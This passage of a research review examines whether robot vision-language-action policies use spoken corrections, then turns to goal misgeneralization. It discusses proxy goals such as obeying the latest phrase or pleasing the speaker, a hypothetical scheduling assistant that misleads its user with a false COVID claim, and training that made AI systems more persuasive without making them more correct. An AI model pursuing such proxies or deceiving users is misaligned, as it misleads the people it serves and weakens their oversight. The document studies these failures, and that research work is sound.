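In the hammer task, the robot initially succeeded in 54% of trials (b). After a correction, it succeeded in 63.5% of the trials it had failed (ρ) and failed in 29.1% of those it had completed (β), for a net gain of 13.5 percentage points. In a plain rerun, ρ was 43.2% and β was 36.8%, so the recoveries and new failures cancelled out and the overall success rate did not change.

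An interruption can help a robot regardless of its content. Sheng and colleagues found that a script returning the arm to its position before it got stuck worked about as well as the trained network, while pausing the arm did not help. A spoken correction that makes a robot back up and start over might therefore work for reasons that have little to do with the words.

Results on physical robots vary just as much. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) had an inexpensive arm put a green ball in a basket from ten fixed starting arrangements. When Cowling tested the same trained model twice, the two scores differed on average by 2 successes out of 10. An improvement from 4 to 6 successes after a correction could easily be due to chance.

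### What to compare a correction with

Researchers can separate the effect of a correction's meaning from these other effects by replacing only the correction.

| Control | What the robot receives | What it helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retry | The original instruction again | Luck on another attempt |
| Neutral sentence | Extra text without advice | The effect of a longer input |
| Paraphrase | The original instruction in new words | The effect of any change in wording |
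| Wrong next step | A command for a different part of the task | The effect of any short command |
| Inverted correction | The correction with its content reversed | Everything except the meaning |

If a policy uses corrections well, it should succeed more often after true corrections than on a plain retry, and less often after inverted ones. The most informative comparison is between true and inverted corrections, because they are similar in length, style and timing. If both lead to fewer successes than a plain retry, the extra words may be disrupting the policy's behavior.

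### True corrections that helped no more than false ones

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, ran these comparisons on five VLAs, two of them designed to follow instructions more closely. They tested whether the models could use instructions about how to do a task, rather than which task to do. The tasks were short and simulated, such as putting a carrot on a plate.

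Whenever a run failed, Gemini 3.1 Pro received the video and a timeline of the gripper's movements, and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. One correction was to move the gripper further right, to line it up with the handle of a spoon before closing it. The inverted version was to move the gripper further left, toward the bowl of the spoon, after opening it. Park and colleagues checked 50 of the true corrections against the videos. They judged that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that the robot could carry out all 50.

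The robot then started again from the same position, with the correction added to the end of its instruction. The table shows how many of the failed runs succeeded the second time.

| Models | Failed runs | Plain retry | True correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three general VLAs | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
| Two instruction-following VLAs | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

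With the general VLAs, true corrections rescued fewer than half as many runs as saying nothing did, and only about four more runs than inverted corrections did. The other two models did somewhat better with true corrections (20 rescues against 10), but the difference was not statistically significant for either model.

The comparison with retries was uneven because the retries used a new seed, the starting number for a VLA's random choices, while the corrected runs kept the seed that had led to the failure. Park and colleagues kept the old seed so that each correction would apply to the behavior it described, but the new seed gave the retries a fresh chance to succeed.

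An appendix reports a repeat of the corrected runs using the same seed as the retry. Across all five models, true corrections turned 10.8% of failures into successes and inverted ones 10.5%, compared with 20.9% for the retry. The seed therefore doesn't explain why corrections did worse than retries. The small advantage of true corrections over inverted ones also nearly disappeared.

Extra length doesn't explain the poor results either. When the researchers added a neutral sentence that only told the robot to follow the instruction and succeed, 19.7% of the failed runs succeeded, even with the original seed. Something about the content of the corrections disrupted the models, even though they didn't use its meaning.

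Other policies are similarly sensitive to an instruction's wording but insensitive to its meaning. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) changed the instructions given to four robot policies and scored them on the original task. Replacing the instruction with a random sentence lowered success for all four. Replacing only the noun usually lowered it less, although a robot that understood the new noun would have gone for a different object and failed the original task.

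Park and colleagues considered whether the corrections were badly timed, since the robot received them at the start of a run and many concerned a later moment. But in nearly half of the failures, the critical mistake began with the first movement, and corrections were no more effective in those cases.

In another test, a second model watched the robot during the run and could give advice every eight steps. When it gave advice only after detecting a failure, the general VLAs' average success rate barely changed, from 69.4% to 68.2%. When it named the next movement at every opportunity, the rate fell to 56.5%. Some of the advice may have been wrong, so this test is weaker evidence about the VLAs than the comparison with inverted corrections.

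### Learning directions without learning to succeed

Park and colleagues suspect the training data cause the problem. In a typical robot dataset, each recording has one sentence for the whole task, in which the arm approaches an object, grasps it and carries it away. From such data, a policy can learn which task a sentence refers to without learning how words relate to particular movements.

To test this, the researchers divided 43,771 recordings into segments and had a language model write an instruction for each. One instruction was to move down over a spoon and close the gripper around it. The researchers trained the five VLAs on the usual instructions with these new ones added, and trained control copies the same way without them.

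They then measured whether the robots moved in the direction they were told to. If the true correction said "right" and the inverted one said "left", the gripper's path should lie further right after the true one. This happened in 53.5% of cases for the original models and 52.7% for the control copies, close to the 50% expected by chance. For the models trained on segments, the figure was 84.4%. The typical difference between the two paths also grew, from about 0.2 cm to 1.7 cm.

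This is good evidence that the new training taught the models something about what the words mean, but it improved their success at the tasks much less.

| Models | Plain retry | True correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control copies | 13.1% | 5.9% | 3.8% |
| Trained on segments | 14.4% | 12.1% | 9.6% |

True corrections did less harm than before but were still no better than a retry on average. Only one of the five models did significantly better with true corrections than with inverted ones. Park and colleagues note that a robot can often solve these tasks from the camera image alone and that many failures are bad luck, so success is a poor measure of whether the robot follows instructions. The wording may also matter, because "further to the right" gives no distance and a gripper that moves in the correct direction can still miss the spoon.

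The experiment doesn't show which feature of the new sentences was responsible. They changed during each recording, and they also described movements, which the original instructions rarely did.

### Preferences that only the sentence reveals

Park and colleagues also created SIMPLER-IN, a set of tasks that a robot can do reliably only by using the instruction (IN stands for "instruction necessity"). In one, the robot has to pick up a carrot by either its green end or its orange end, depending on what the person wants. In another, it has to put a spoon on either the near or the far half of a towel. Nothing in the scene shows which option the person wants, so the goal is ambiguous without the instruction. The two options in each task are equally common, which leaves one bit of uncertainty, and understanding the instruction removes it.

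The models did not use the information about which end or half was requested. When the segment-trained models completed the basic task, they grasped the requested end of the carrot 35% of the time and used the requested half of the towel 44% of the time. Ignoring the sentence would have given about 50%. The original models scored 55% and 53%, also close to chance.

In a third task, a barrier that the cameras could not see blocked one side of the carrot, and the instruction specified which side was open. In every successful run, by every model, the gripper passed over the barrier instead of going around it.

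The training sentences probably explain this. Directions of movement, such as "left" or "down", appeared in 83.5% of them. Fewer than 1 in 400 mentioned the near or far part of something, and about 1 in 25,000 identified part of an object by its color. The models had learned to respond to the kind of advice they had practiced with, but not to other kinds. Each model had only 24 runs per task, but the pattern was similar across all five.

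These tests used one type of robot arm in one simulator, and the researchers trained only part of each network. More extensive training might give better results.

### Naming the next step for a stalled robot

Words can make a difference when a robot fails to choose the right next step. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in simulated kitchens with two policies, a VLA and a policy that also predicted future camera images. They succeeded on 86% and 79% of single-skill tasks, such as opening a cabinet, but often stalled partway through longer tasks. For example, a robot might put a croissant in a pan but never turn on the stove, although its instruction had mentioned both.

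The researchers saved 500 of these stalled states and resumed each one several times with different instructions. Software that could read the simulator's internal state replaced the original instruction with the next unfinished step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." This made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete its next subgoal within 320 steps.

Luck can't explain much of this improvement, because stalled robots made no progress in 97% of continuations when the instruction stayed the same. But the gain was only 10.5 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 3% to 13%, so most stalled robots still failed to complete the next subgoal.

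Tao and colleagues used 228 of the states to test whether the content of the new instruction mattered. Paraphrasing the original instruction raised the completion rate by only 1.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. Giving the correct next step produced a completion rate 9.4 points higher than the paraphrase did. When the new instruction named a wrong step, the robot was less likely to finish the whole task than with the original instruction. Unlike the VLAs that Park and colleagues tested, these policies clearly responded to the instruction's content.

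Being told the correct step gave the agents no new information about the person's goal, since the original instruction already named every step, but it made the information they already had easier to use. Similarly, GPL did better with corrections that named one subgoal at a time than another agent did with the whole list of subgoals.

Coaching from the start was less successful. A vision-language model used the camera images to generate an instruction for the next step before each short series of movements, about 43 times per run. Across 18 long tasks, the success rate fell from 47.4% without coaching to 41.9% with it. The coached policy completed 28.7% of the runs it had failed alone. By the formula above, it must also have failed about 43% of the runs it had completed alone. Some of these changes would have happened by chance, but the overall loss suggests that frequent coaching disrupts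 a robot that is already doing well.

The successful coached runs were more useful as training data. Tao and colleagues replaced the coach's sentences with the original task instruction and trained the second policy on the result. The policy then succeeded 59.3% of the time without a coach, compared with 51.9% after an equal amount of training on its own successes and 49.4% after training on extra human demonstrations. The coach had access to the simulator's state while the 59.3% policy's data was collected. When the coach had only camera images, the figure was 56.8%. As with *Yell At Your Robot*, this improvement comes from changing the weights, not from learning within a session.

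### Turning the sentence into a push

Kwon and colleagues convert a spoken or written correction into a push on the robot's movements, so the VLA doesn't have to understand the sentence. This push can repair an execution error, but not a mistake about which bowl the person meant. Execution errors accounted for under a quarter of the failing instructions, so the method could not have fixed most failures.

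A language model turns each part of the sentence into a direction, a size and a time window. "Slightly" means 30% to 50% of the largest movement the controller allows in one step, "more" means 50% to 80%, and "much" means 80% to 100%. The researchers chose these ranges after a few trials and used the same ones for every speaker.

The pushes recovered 65 of 139 failed runs on tasks the VLA had trained on. On unfamiliar tasks, they recovered 33 of 328, although Kwon and colleagues wrote corrections for only four of the unfamiliar instructions. It is unclear how many of these recoveries were luck, because Kwon and colleagues did not compare the pushes with plain reruns. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, plain reruns rescued 21% to 43% of failures, depending on the task.

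Kwon and colleagues had a language model watch the same failures and write corrections in the same form. It recovered none of them in up to ten attempts. This suggests that few would have been recovered by luck alone, but bad corrections may also have spoiled runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues think the person did better because they had a better sense of how large the error was and when it happened.

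Their tests on a real arm are more convincing. After they moved the robot's base, it succeeded in only 10 of 30 attempts to pick up and place an object in each of two tests. One sentence of correction per group of failing attempts raised both results to 30 of 30. With a new object, success rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The researchers applied the correction to every attempt in these groups, including any that would have succeeded without it, so the results cover all attempts and not just the failures it fixed. The method worked well because the robot kept missing in the same way. When folding a shirt or stacking boxes, the robot never got past the first step and failed all 30 times with or without a correction.

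Repeating the same correction can do harm when the error varies between runs. In a simulated task of putting a mug in a microwave, applying one correction to all 50 runs fixed 5 of the 9 failures but caused 8 of the 41 successful runs to fail.

### Why some sentences work and others don't

Park and colleagues and Tao and colleagues gave their robots different kinds of sentences, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Tao and colleagues replaced the instruction with a short command in the format the policies had trained on, and each command named a skill the policies already had. Park and colleagues added free-form advice about fine movements to the end of an instruction, a combination unfamiliar to the original models.

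Park and colleagues' live test supports this explanation. When the second model named the next movement every eight steps, the control copies' success rate fell by 13 points. The models trained on segments, whose training included similar sentences, lost only 2 points on average. The steerable VLA that Chen and colleagues trained for the same type of robot arm also followed phrases such as "move left". The original VLAs' failure therefore doesn't seem to be a basic limit of this type of model.

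The starting points also differed. Tao and colleagues chose robots that were stuck and almost never recovered alone, so luck could explain few of the recoveries that followed helpful advice. But many of Park and colleagues' robots needed only another try.

Small changes in wording can affect whether a robot succeeds, even when the meaning stays the same. *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026) found that the robot policy π0.5 succeeded 100% of the time when told to "switch on the stove" but only 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". On tasks from its training data, convoluted phrasing lowered its success rate from 97% to 47%. On tasks outside its training data, standard, natural and convoluted phrasings all gave about 50%, although the best phrasings found by search raised this to 66%. The policy's behavior seems to depend on wording mainly in tasks where training made the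 wording useful.

Plain language does not guarantee success, however. In another comparison, the robot always succeeded when told to "fire up the stove" but succeeded only 6% of the time when told to "turn on the stove". A person would be unlikely to guess this. Watts and Cui had a language model analyze the results of many phrasings and write 10 to 20 rules for rewording instructions. On tasks not used to develop the rules, rewording each instruction once raised another VLA's success rate by a relative 16% to 27%, except when the instruction already had its standard wording.

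Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, go further and train a second model to find effective sentences for a fixed VLA. Their method works as follows:

1. A vision-language model describes what the robot is doing throughout recorded runs, and the second model learns to produce similar descriptions.
2. A language model rewrites a whole series of these descriptions in 16 ways.
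3. The VLA tries the task with each version, and the researchers keep the one that improves success most over the original instruction.
4. The second model learns to produce the successful sentences from the current camera image and the task.

Accurate descriptions alone were not enough. After the first step, the second model guided the robot better than a general-purpose model without this training in the scenes it had trained on, but worse in new scenes. It improved in both kinds of scene after learning which sentences worked.

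Jeong and colleagues also trained a predictor of whether new sentences would help, so the system could keep the original instruction when they would not. In simulation, success was 70.9% when the system always intervened, 75.0% when it could decline, and 76.0% after the researchers made the predictor more cautious. When intervening would have hurt, the cautious version intervened 9% of the time, down from 39%. On a real robot arm, the rate fell from 61% to 2%. The method can guarantee a low rate only in situations like those used to set the level of caution.

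Robots did better with sentences that changed during the run than with a single fixed rewording (75.0% compared with 71.3%). In one demonstration, the robot put a cube in the correct bin and a person took it out. The system told the robot to put it back, and the robot did. A robot that received only the original instruction put the cube in the wrong bin.

A system like this could help rephrase a person's correction in words that a particular VLA can use. But in these experiments it received only the task and the camera images, so it had no new information about what the person wanted. Better wording can raise the success rate without making the goal any less ambiguous.

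### What the tests imply for policies trained on corrections

None of the VLAs in these tests had been meta-trained on sessions with a series of corrections. The results show that a robot that can follow task instructions can't necessarily use corrections, but they leave open whether meta-training would teach it to. Co-Reyes and colleagues' small network did learn to use the content of corrections, at least when the corrections named the next subgoal, and even Park and colleagues' fairly brief training on single sentences made robots much more likely to move in the right direction.

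SIMPLER-IN, however, gives reason to think that a policy meta-trained only on corrections about direction may still ignore one about which part of an object to hold. Practice with many kinds of correction might teach something more general, but these experiments can't show whether it would.

A fair comparison must also account for memory, because a policy trained to use its memory of a failure may improve on its second attempt without receiving any words. *MEM* (2026) describes a VLA that keeps recent events in its input. After a failure, a person took over and demonstrated a better way, such as grasping a chopstick at a different height. The researchers trained the VLA on these demonstrations while keeping the failed attempt in its memory. It learned to change its approach after seeing its own mistake, and did so much better than a version without memory. To measure what words add for a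 meta-trained policy, researchers should compare it with one that remembers its failures but receives no corrections, since a robot that retries without memory would be too weak a baseline.

If a policy uses what corrections say, an inverted correction should make it do worse than retrying with no correction. The size of that drop also shows how much harm a person's mistaken correction could do.

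A series of corrections allows a stricter test. Suppose a person says "move a little left" and then "a bit more". Researchers could put the robot in the same position twice and, the second time, change "left" to "right" in its record of the first correction while leaving "a bit more" as it is. If the robot then moves right instead of left, it must be using the first correction to interpret the second.

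## Whether training on corrections prevents wrong learned goals

An agent that understands corrections may still have learned the wrong goal in training. The best-known example of a wrong learned goal comes from CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the right end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still made its way skillfully to the right end and generally ignored the coin.

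Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but behaves as if it had a different goal from the one rewarded in training. An agent that got confused and walked into a monster would show a failure of ability instead. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right end" required the same behavior in every training level, and the second was apparently easier to learn.

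### What later work has added

The experiment is five years old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses it to explain the problem. More recent research has looked at how much training data it takes to keep agents from learning wrong goals, and at which goals they learn.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a small share may or may not be enough. Suppose the highest possible score in a level is 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the true goal from the proxy goal. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere loses at most α on average. If training can stop anywhere within ε of the best possible average, and α is no larger than ε, the agent may end up with either goal. In their experiments with a mouse in a maze, standard training needed about 10% of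 the training levels to separate the goals in two environments, and about 1% in a third.

The researchers also tested a way to train with fewer levels that separate the intended goal from the proxy goal. Their software selects levels in which the agent scores far below the best possible score, which tend to be those where the proxy goal fails. In a maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, this worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the goals. The most advanced version, which could calculate the best possible score exactly, worked in all three environments even when such levels were extremely rare. A version that had to estimate the best score did worse than standard training in the most complex environment. The approach also needs a reward that is reliable in the rare levels, and either some of those levels to start from or a way to create them.

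Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. To study which goals the agents had learned, the researchers put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They fitted a single score for each object to some of the pairs, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.7% of the others. Agents kept some of their preference for features of the first object even after three million steps of training on the second. If this holds for larger systems, adding correction training at the end may not erase goals that the agent learned earlier.

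It is still hard to predict which feature an agent will favor. Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more than color. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time.

### The case for training on corrections

The coin agent could do well in training with one fixed habit because the goal never changed. Meta-training on corrections changes the goal from session to session, so a policy that always interprets an instruction the same way will often be wrong. In the block-pushing task of Co-Reyes and colleagues, an agent given only the instruction left the block well short of the target. Such failures give the agent a strong incentive to find out what the person wants, whereas a proxy goal that fails in one training level out of a hundred reduces reward very little.

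Corrections might also help after an agent has learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues could change their agent's goal only by training it again, but a policy that follows corrections might change its behavior after one sentence. The person can also correct it without waiting for it to notice that something is wrong.

A person can correct an agent without waiting to be asked, which matters because agents with wrong goals are bad at noticing that their goals are wrong. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested an agent in a coin-collecting game that could ask an expert which action to take. In one set of tests, the agent asked whenever it was unsure of its next action. This helped, but asking at random moments worked better. The agent rarely asked when it came to the coin, and mostly asked after it had reached the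 right-hand wall and found no coin there. A person watching the game could have said "go back" as soon as the agent jumped over the coin.

However, changing the goal between sessions penalizes a proxy only if the proxy gives the wrong answer in some of them, so correction training can be very effective against one wrong goal and do nothing about another. GPL's training, for example, penalized the agent for having a fixed target for the block, but not for ignoring the block's route.

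### The coin experiment with a teacher

Suppose a teacher comments on each of the coin agent's attempts. "Go right" fits both the goal of getting the coin and the goal of reaching the right end. The teacher can distinguish the two by saying "You missed the coin", but only if the agent has reached the right end without getting the coin, which never happens when every training level has the coin there.

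The teacher might still say "you missed the coin" in training, for example after a monster has killed the agent halfway through the level. But because the coin is always at the right end, the correct response is always to get further right. A network that learns its vocabulary from scratch, as GPL's did, could learn that "coin" means the end of the level. If the coin is later in the middle and the teacher says the same sentence, the agent may run to the right end again. The limit on what feedback can reveal about a goal therefore also applies to what it can reveal about the meanings of words.

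The agent may not even represent the coin internally. Trinh and colleagues trained two additional networks to determine when the agent should get help, using levels with moved coins. The network that received the screen image requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other network, which received only the agent's internal activations, requested help 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent, and it seemed to rely on ledges instead. The researchers suspect that the agent's activations contain no information about the coin, since only the coin's location had ever been useful to the agent. If so, the agent would have no internal representation of the coin to which a correction could be linked.

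A pretrained model has an advantage because it has already learned what a coin is from other data. But the controlled tests on robots showed that a model can have a word in its vocabulary without the word guiding its movements. The language of the corrections may also lack words for some goals. Dorn et al., in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, studied agents in a simple environment where only some goals could be specified explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason.

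Correction training and ordinary training on rewards both work if enough training sessions put the coin somewhere else. Correction training would have a distinct benefit if practice with *other* goals carried over to the coin. An agent that has often heard "you missed the gem" and "you missed the key" might learn that such a sentence means it should go to the object named, wherever that is. This seems plausible, especially for a pretrained model, but it assumes that the agent will generalize correctly, which is what fails in goal misgeneralization.

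### New wrong goals that involve the teacher

A teacher also adds new regularities to the training data, and a network may learn these instead of the intended goal.

| Possible learned goal | Why it works in training | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the latest phrase | The teacher is always right | The person misspeaks, or a bystander says something |
| End the corrections | They stop when the task is done | The person can't see the failure, or gives up |
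| Please whoever is speaking | Approval and success go together | The person approves of a bad result |

The training method affects which of these wrong goals an agent is most likely to learn. GPL's scripted teacher never made a mistake, which favors obeying the latest phrase. Liang and colleagues' robot-teaching model learned from sessions that people had declared successful, and it searches for the continuation with the fewest turns, which is close to making the end of the corrections the goal. Klissarov and colleagues, like Cook and colleagues, reward their language models for answers that a program has checked, so pleasing the teacher brings no reward unless the answer is also right.

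An agent can get a person to stop correcting it without doing what they asked. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned before the pandemic to book restaurants. When the user asks for a video call instead, the assistant replies that vaccinated people can't catch COVID, and the user gives in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an actual experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct but did not make the answers correct more often. The report classifies this as a flawed training signal, not as goal misgeneralization, because the feedback itself rewarded persuasion.

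Even perfect feedback might not prevent an agent from learning the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers an agent whose training labels are always correct. The agent may learn to predict either the correct label or the label a human would give. Both are optimal in training, but the predictions differ in cases the human would get wrong. Similarly, an agent trained by a perfect teacher might learn to do the task well, or only well enough that the teacher doesn't object.

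A model can learn the usual course of a conversation as a goal. Shah and colleagues gave a large language model, Gopher, ten example dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknown variables before it could do a calculation. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied, "What's 6?" It had apparently learned to ask at least one question before answering. A policy trained only on sessions with corrections might likewise come to depend on being corrected.

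### The agent that followed a misleading partner

The best evidence that teachers can become a proxy goal comes from an agent that learned from demonstrations. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) trained the agent to visit colored spheres in a simulated landscape, in an order that changed from session to session. The agent gained reward for each correct sphere and lost reward for each wrong one. It could often follow a partner that knew the order, but the partner sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent also had to remember the route.

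This agent closely resembles a correction-following policy. Its weights stay fixed during a session, and it uses its memory to infer the current goal from someone else's guidance. Its training also met the main condition in the case for corrections, since no fixed order could do well. The agent learned to follow its partner rather than a fixed order.

Shah and colleagues report that when the partner visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it, collected repeated penalties, and scored far lower than if it had moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to detect the problem. Bhoopchand and colleagues found that when a misleading partner disappeared halfway through, the agent kept repeating the wrong route by itself.

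The agent's training never taught it to distrust a partner. If some training partners had been misleading, the agent could have treated penalties as evidence that its partner was misleading. For example, if 1 in 10 training partners is misleading, and the agent gets a penalty at 5% of spheres with a good partner and at 80% with a misleading one, then by Bayes' rule one penalty lowers the probability that the partner is good from 90% to 36%, and a second lowers it to about 3%. If every training partner is good, the probability starts at 100% and no number of penalties can change it. A network can therefore act as well as possible in such training without learning to respond to penalties.

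Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest the same remedy. They propose training with a variety of partners, including clumsy ones and ones with different goals, so that the agent learns whom to follow and when to explore. They present this as an idea for future work in both their paper and the later journal version, *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*.

Two of their other results are relevant to whether it would succeed. The agent coped well with partners that made random movements up to 30% of the time, although it had never trained with any. But a misleading partner's mistakes are consistent, so they wouldn't tend to cancel out as random ones do. In another experiment, where the landscape stayed small and flat throughout training, the agent first learned to follow its partner, then to remember the route, and eventually to find the correct order by trial and error without help.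 Such an agent would probably be harder to mislead, because it doesn't have to follow its partner.

Training on unreliable advice had mixed results for language models, because the small model that learned to resist misleading plans did so partly by ignoring good ones. Unreliable corrections about goals may be even harder to handle. The agent with the spheres could use its rewards to check whether its partner was reliable, but an agent can't do this when a person misstates what they want.

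### An experiment that could settle the question

No published experiment seems to directly test whether meta-training on corrections in words reduces goal misgeneralization, although one would be easy to overlook. Several studies come close. In Trinh and colleagues' study, an expert supplied actions rather than sentences. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) uses a language model's feedback to retrain the agent, so the agent doesn't learn to take in feedback during a session. *Is Feedback All You Need?* found that training with language feedback helped agents generalize, but an agent can get better at new tasks in general and still choose the wrong goal when two goals call for different actions.

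A direct test could use a game like CoinRun in which each level contains a coin, a gem and a key. In each training session, the person wants one of the three. Sometimes they name it, and sometimes they say only "get the treasure", in which case the agent needs corrections to find out which object they mean. The gem and the key can be anywhere, but the coin is always at the right end. One group of agents trains with corrections, and another trains without them on the same levels, with the same instructions, rewards and number of attempts.

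In the test, the researchers would put the coin somewhere other than the right end, tell each agent to "get the coin", and record what it does on its first attempt and after each correction.

| Result for the correction-trained agents | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| They go for the coin more often on the first attempt | Correction training helps prevent the wrong goal |
| They catch up only after "you missed the coin" | It doesn't prevent the wrong goal, but a correction can repair it |
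| "You failed" helps just as much | They benefit from trying something else, not from the words |
| They keep going to the right end | They learned the same proxy goal and can't be talked out of it |

The difference between prevention and repair matters in practice. A robot that needs one correction before it pursues the right goal is acceptable if its mistakes do little harm, but not if the first mistake breaks something.

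Counting how often an agent reaches the end of the level without the coin would be a better test than counting coins, because an agent heading for the right-hand end often picks up the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the difference may come only from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. With 1,000 test levels per agent, a gap of that size could also easily be due to chance. The researchers should compare their results with those of an agent that can't see the coin, and train several agents of each kind, since two networks with the same training can learn different goals.

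They could then repeat the experiment with the coin away from the right end in 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the training sessions that are about the coin. If agents trained with corrections learned the correct goal at 0.1% and the others needed 10%, correction training would have a large practical benefit, even if it made no difference when the coin was always at the right end in those sessions.

The same agents could be tested for goals that involve the teacher. After a successful correction, researchers would move the coin again while the teacher stayed silent. An agent that has understood the goal should go to the coin's new location, while one that only obeys the latest phrase may return to its old location. In other sessions, the agent would receive its rewards as an input, and the teacher would tell it to go to the right end even though only the coin earns a reward. An agent that kept obeying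 would have the same problem as the agent that followed its partner to the wrong spheres.
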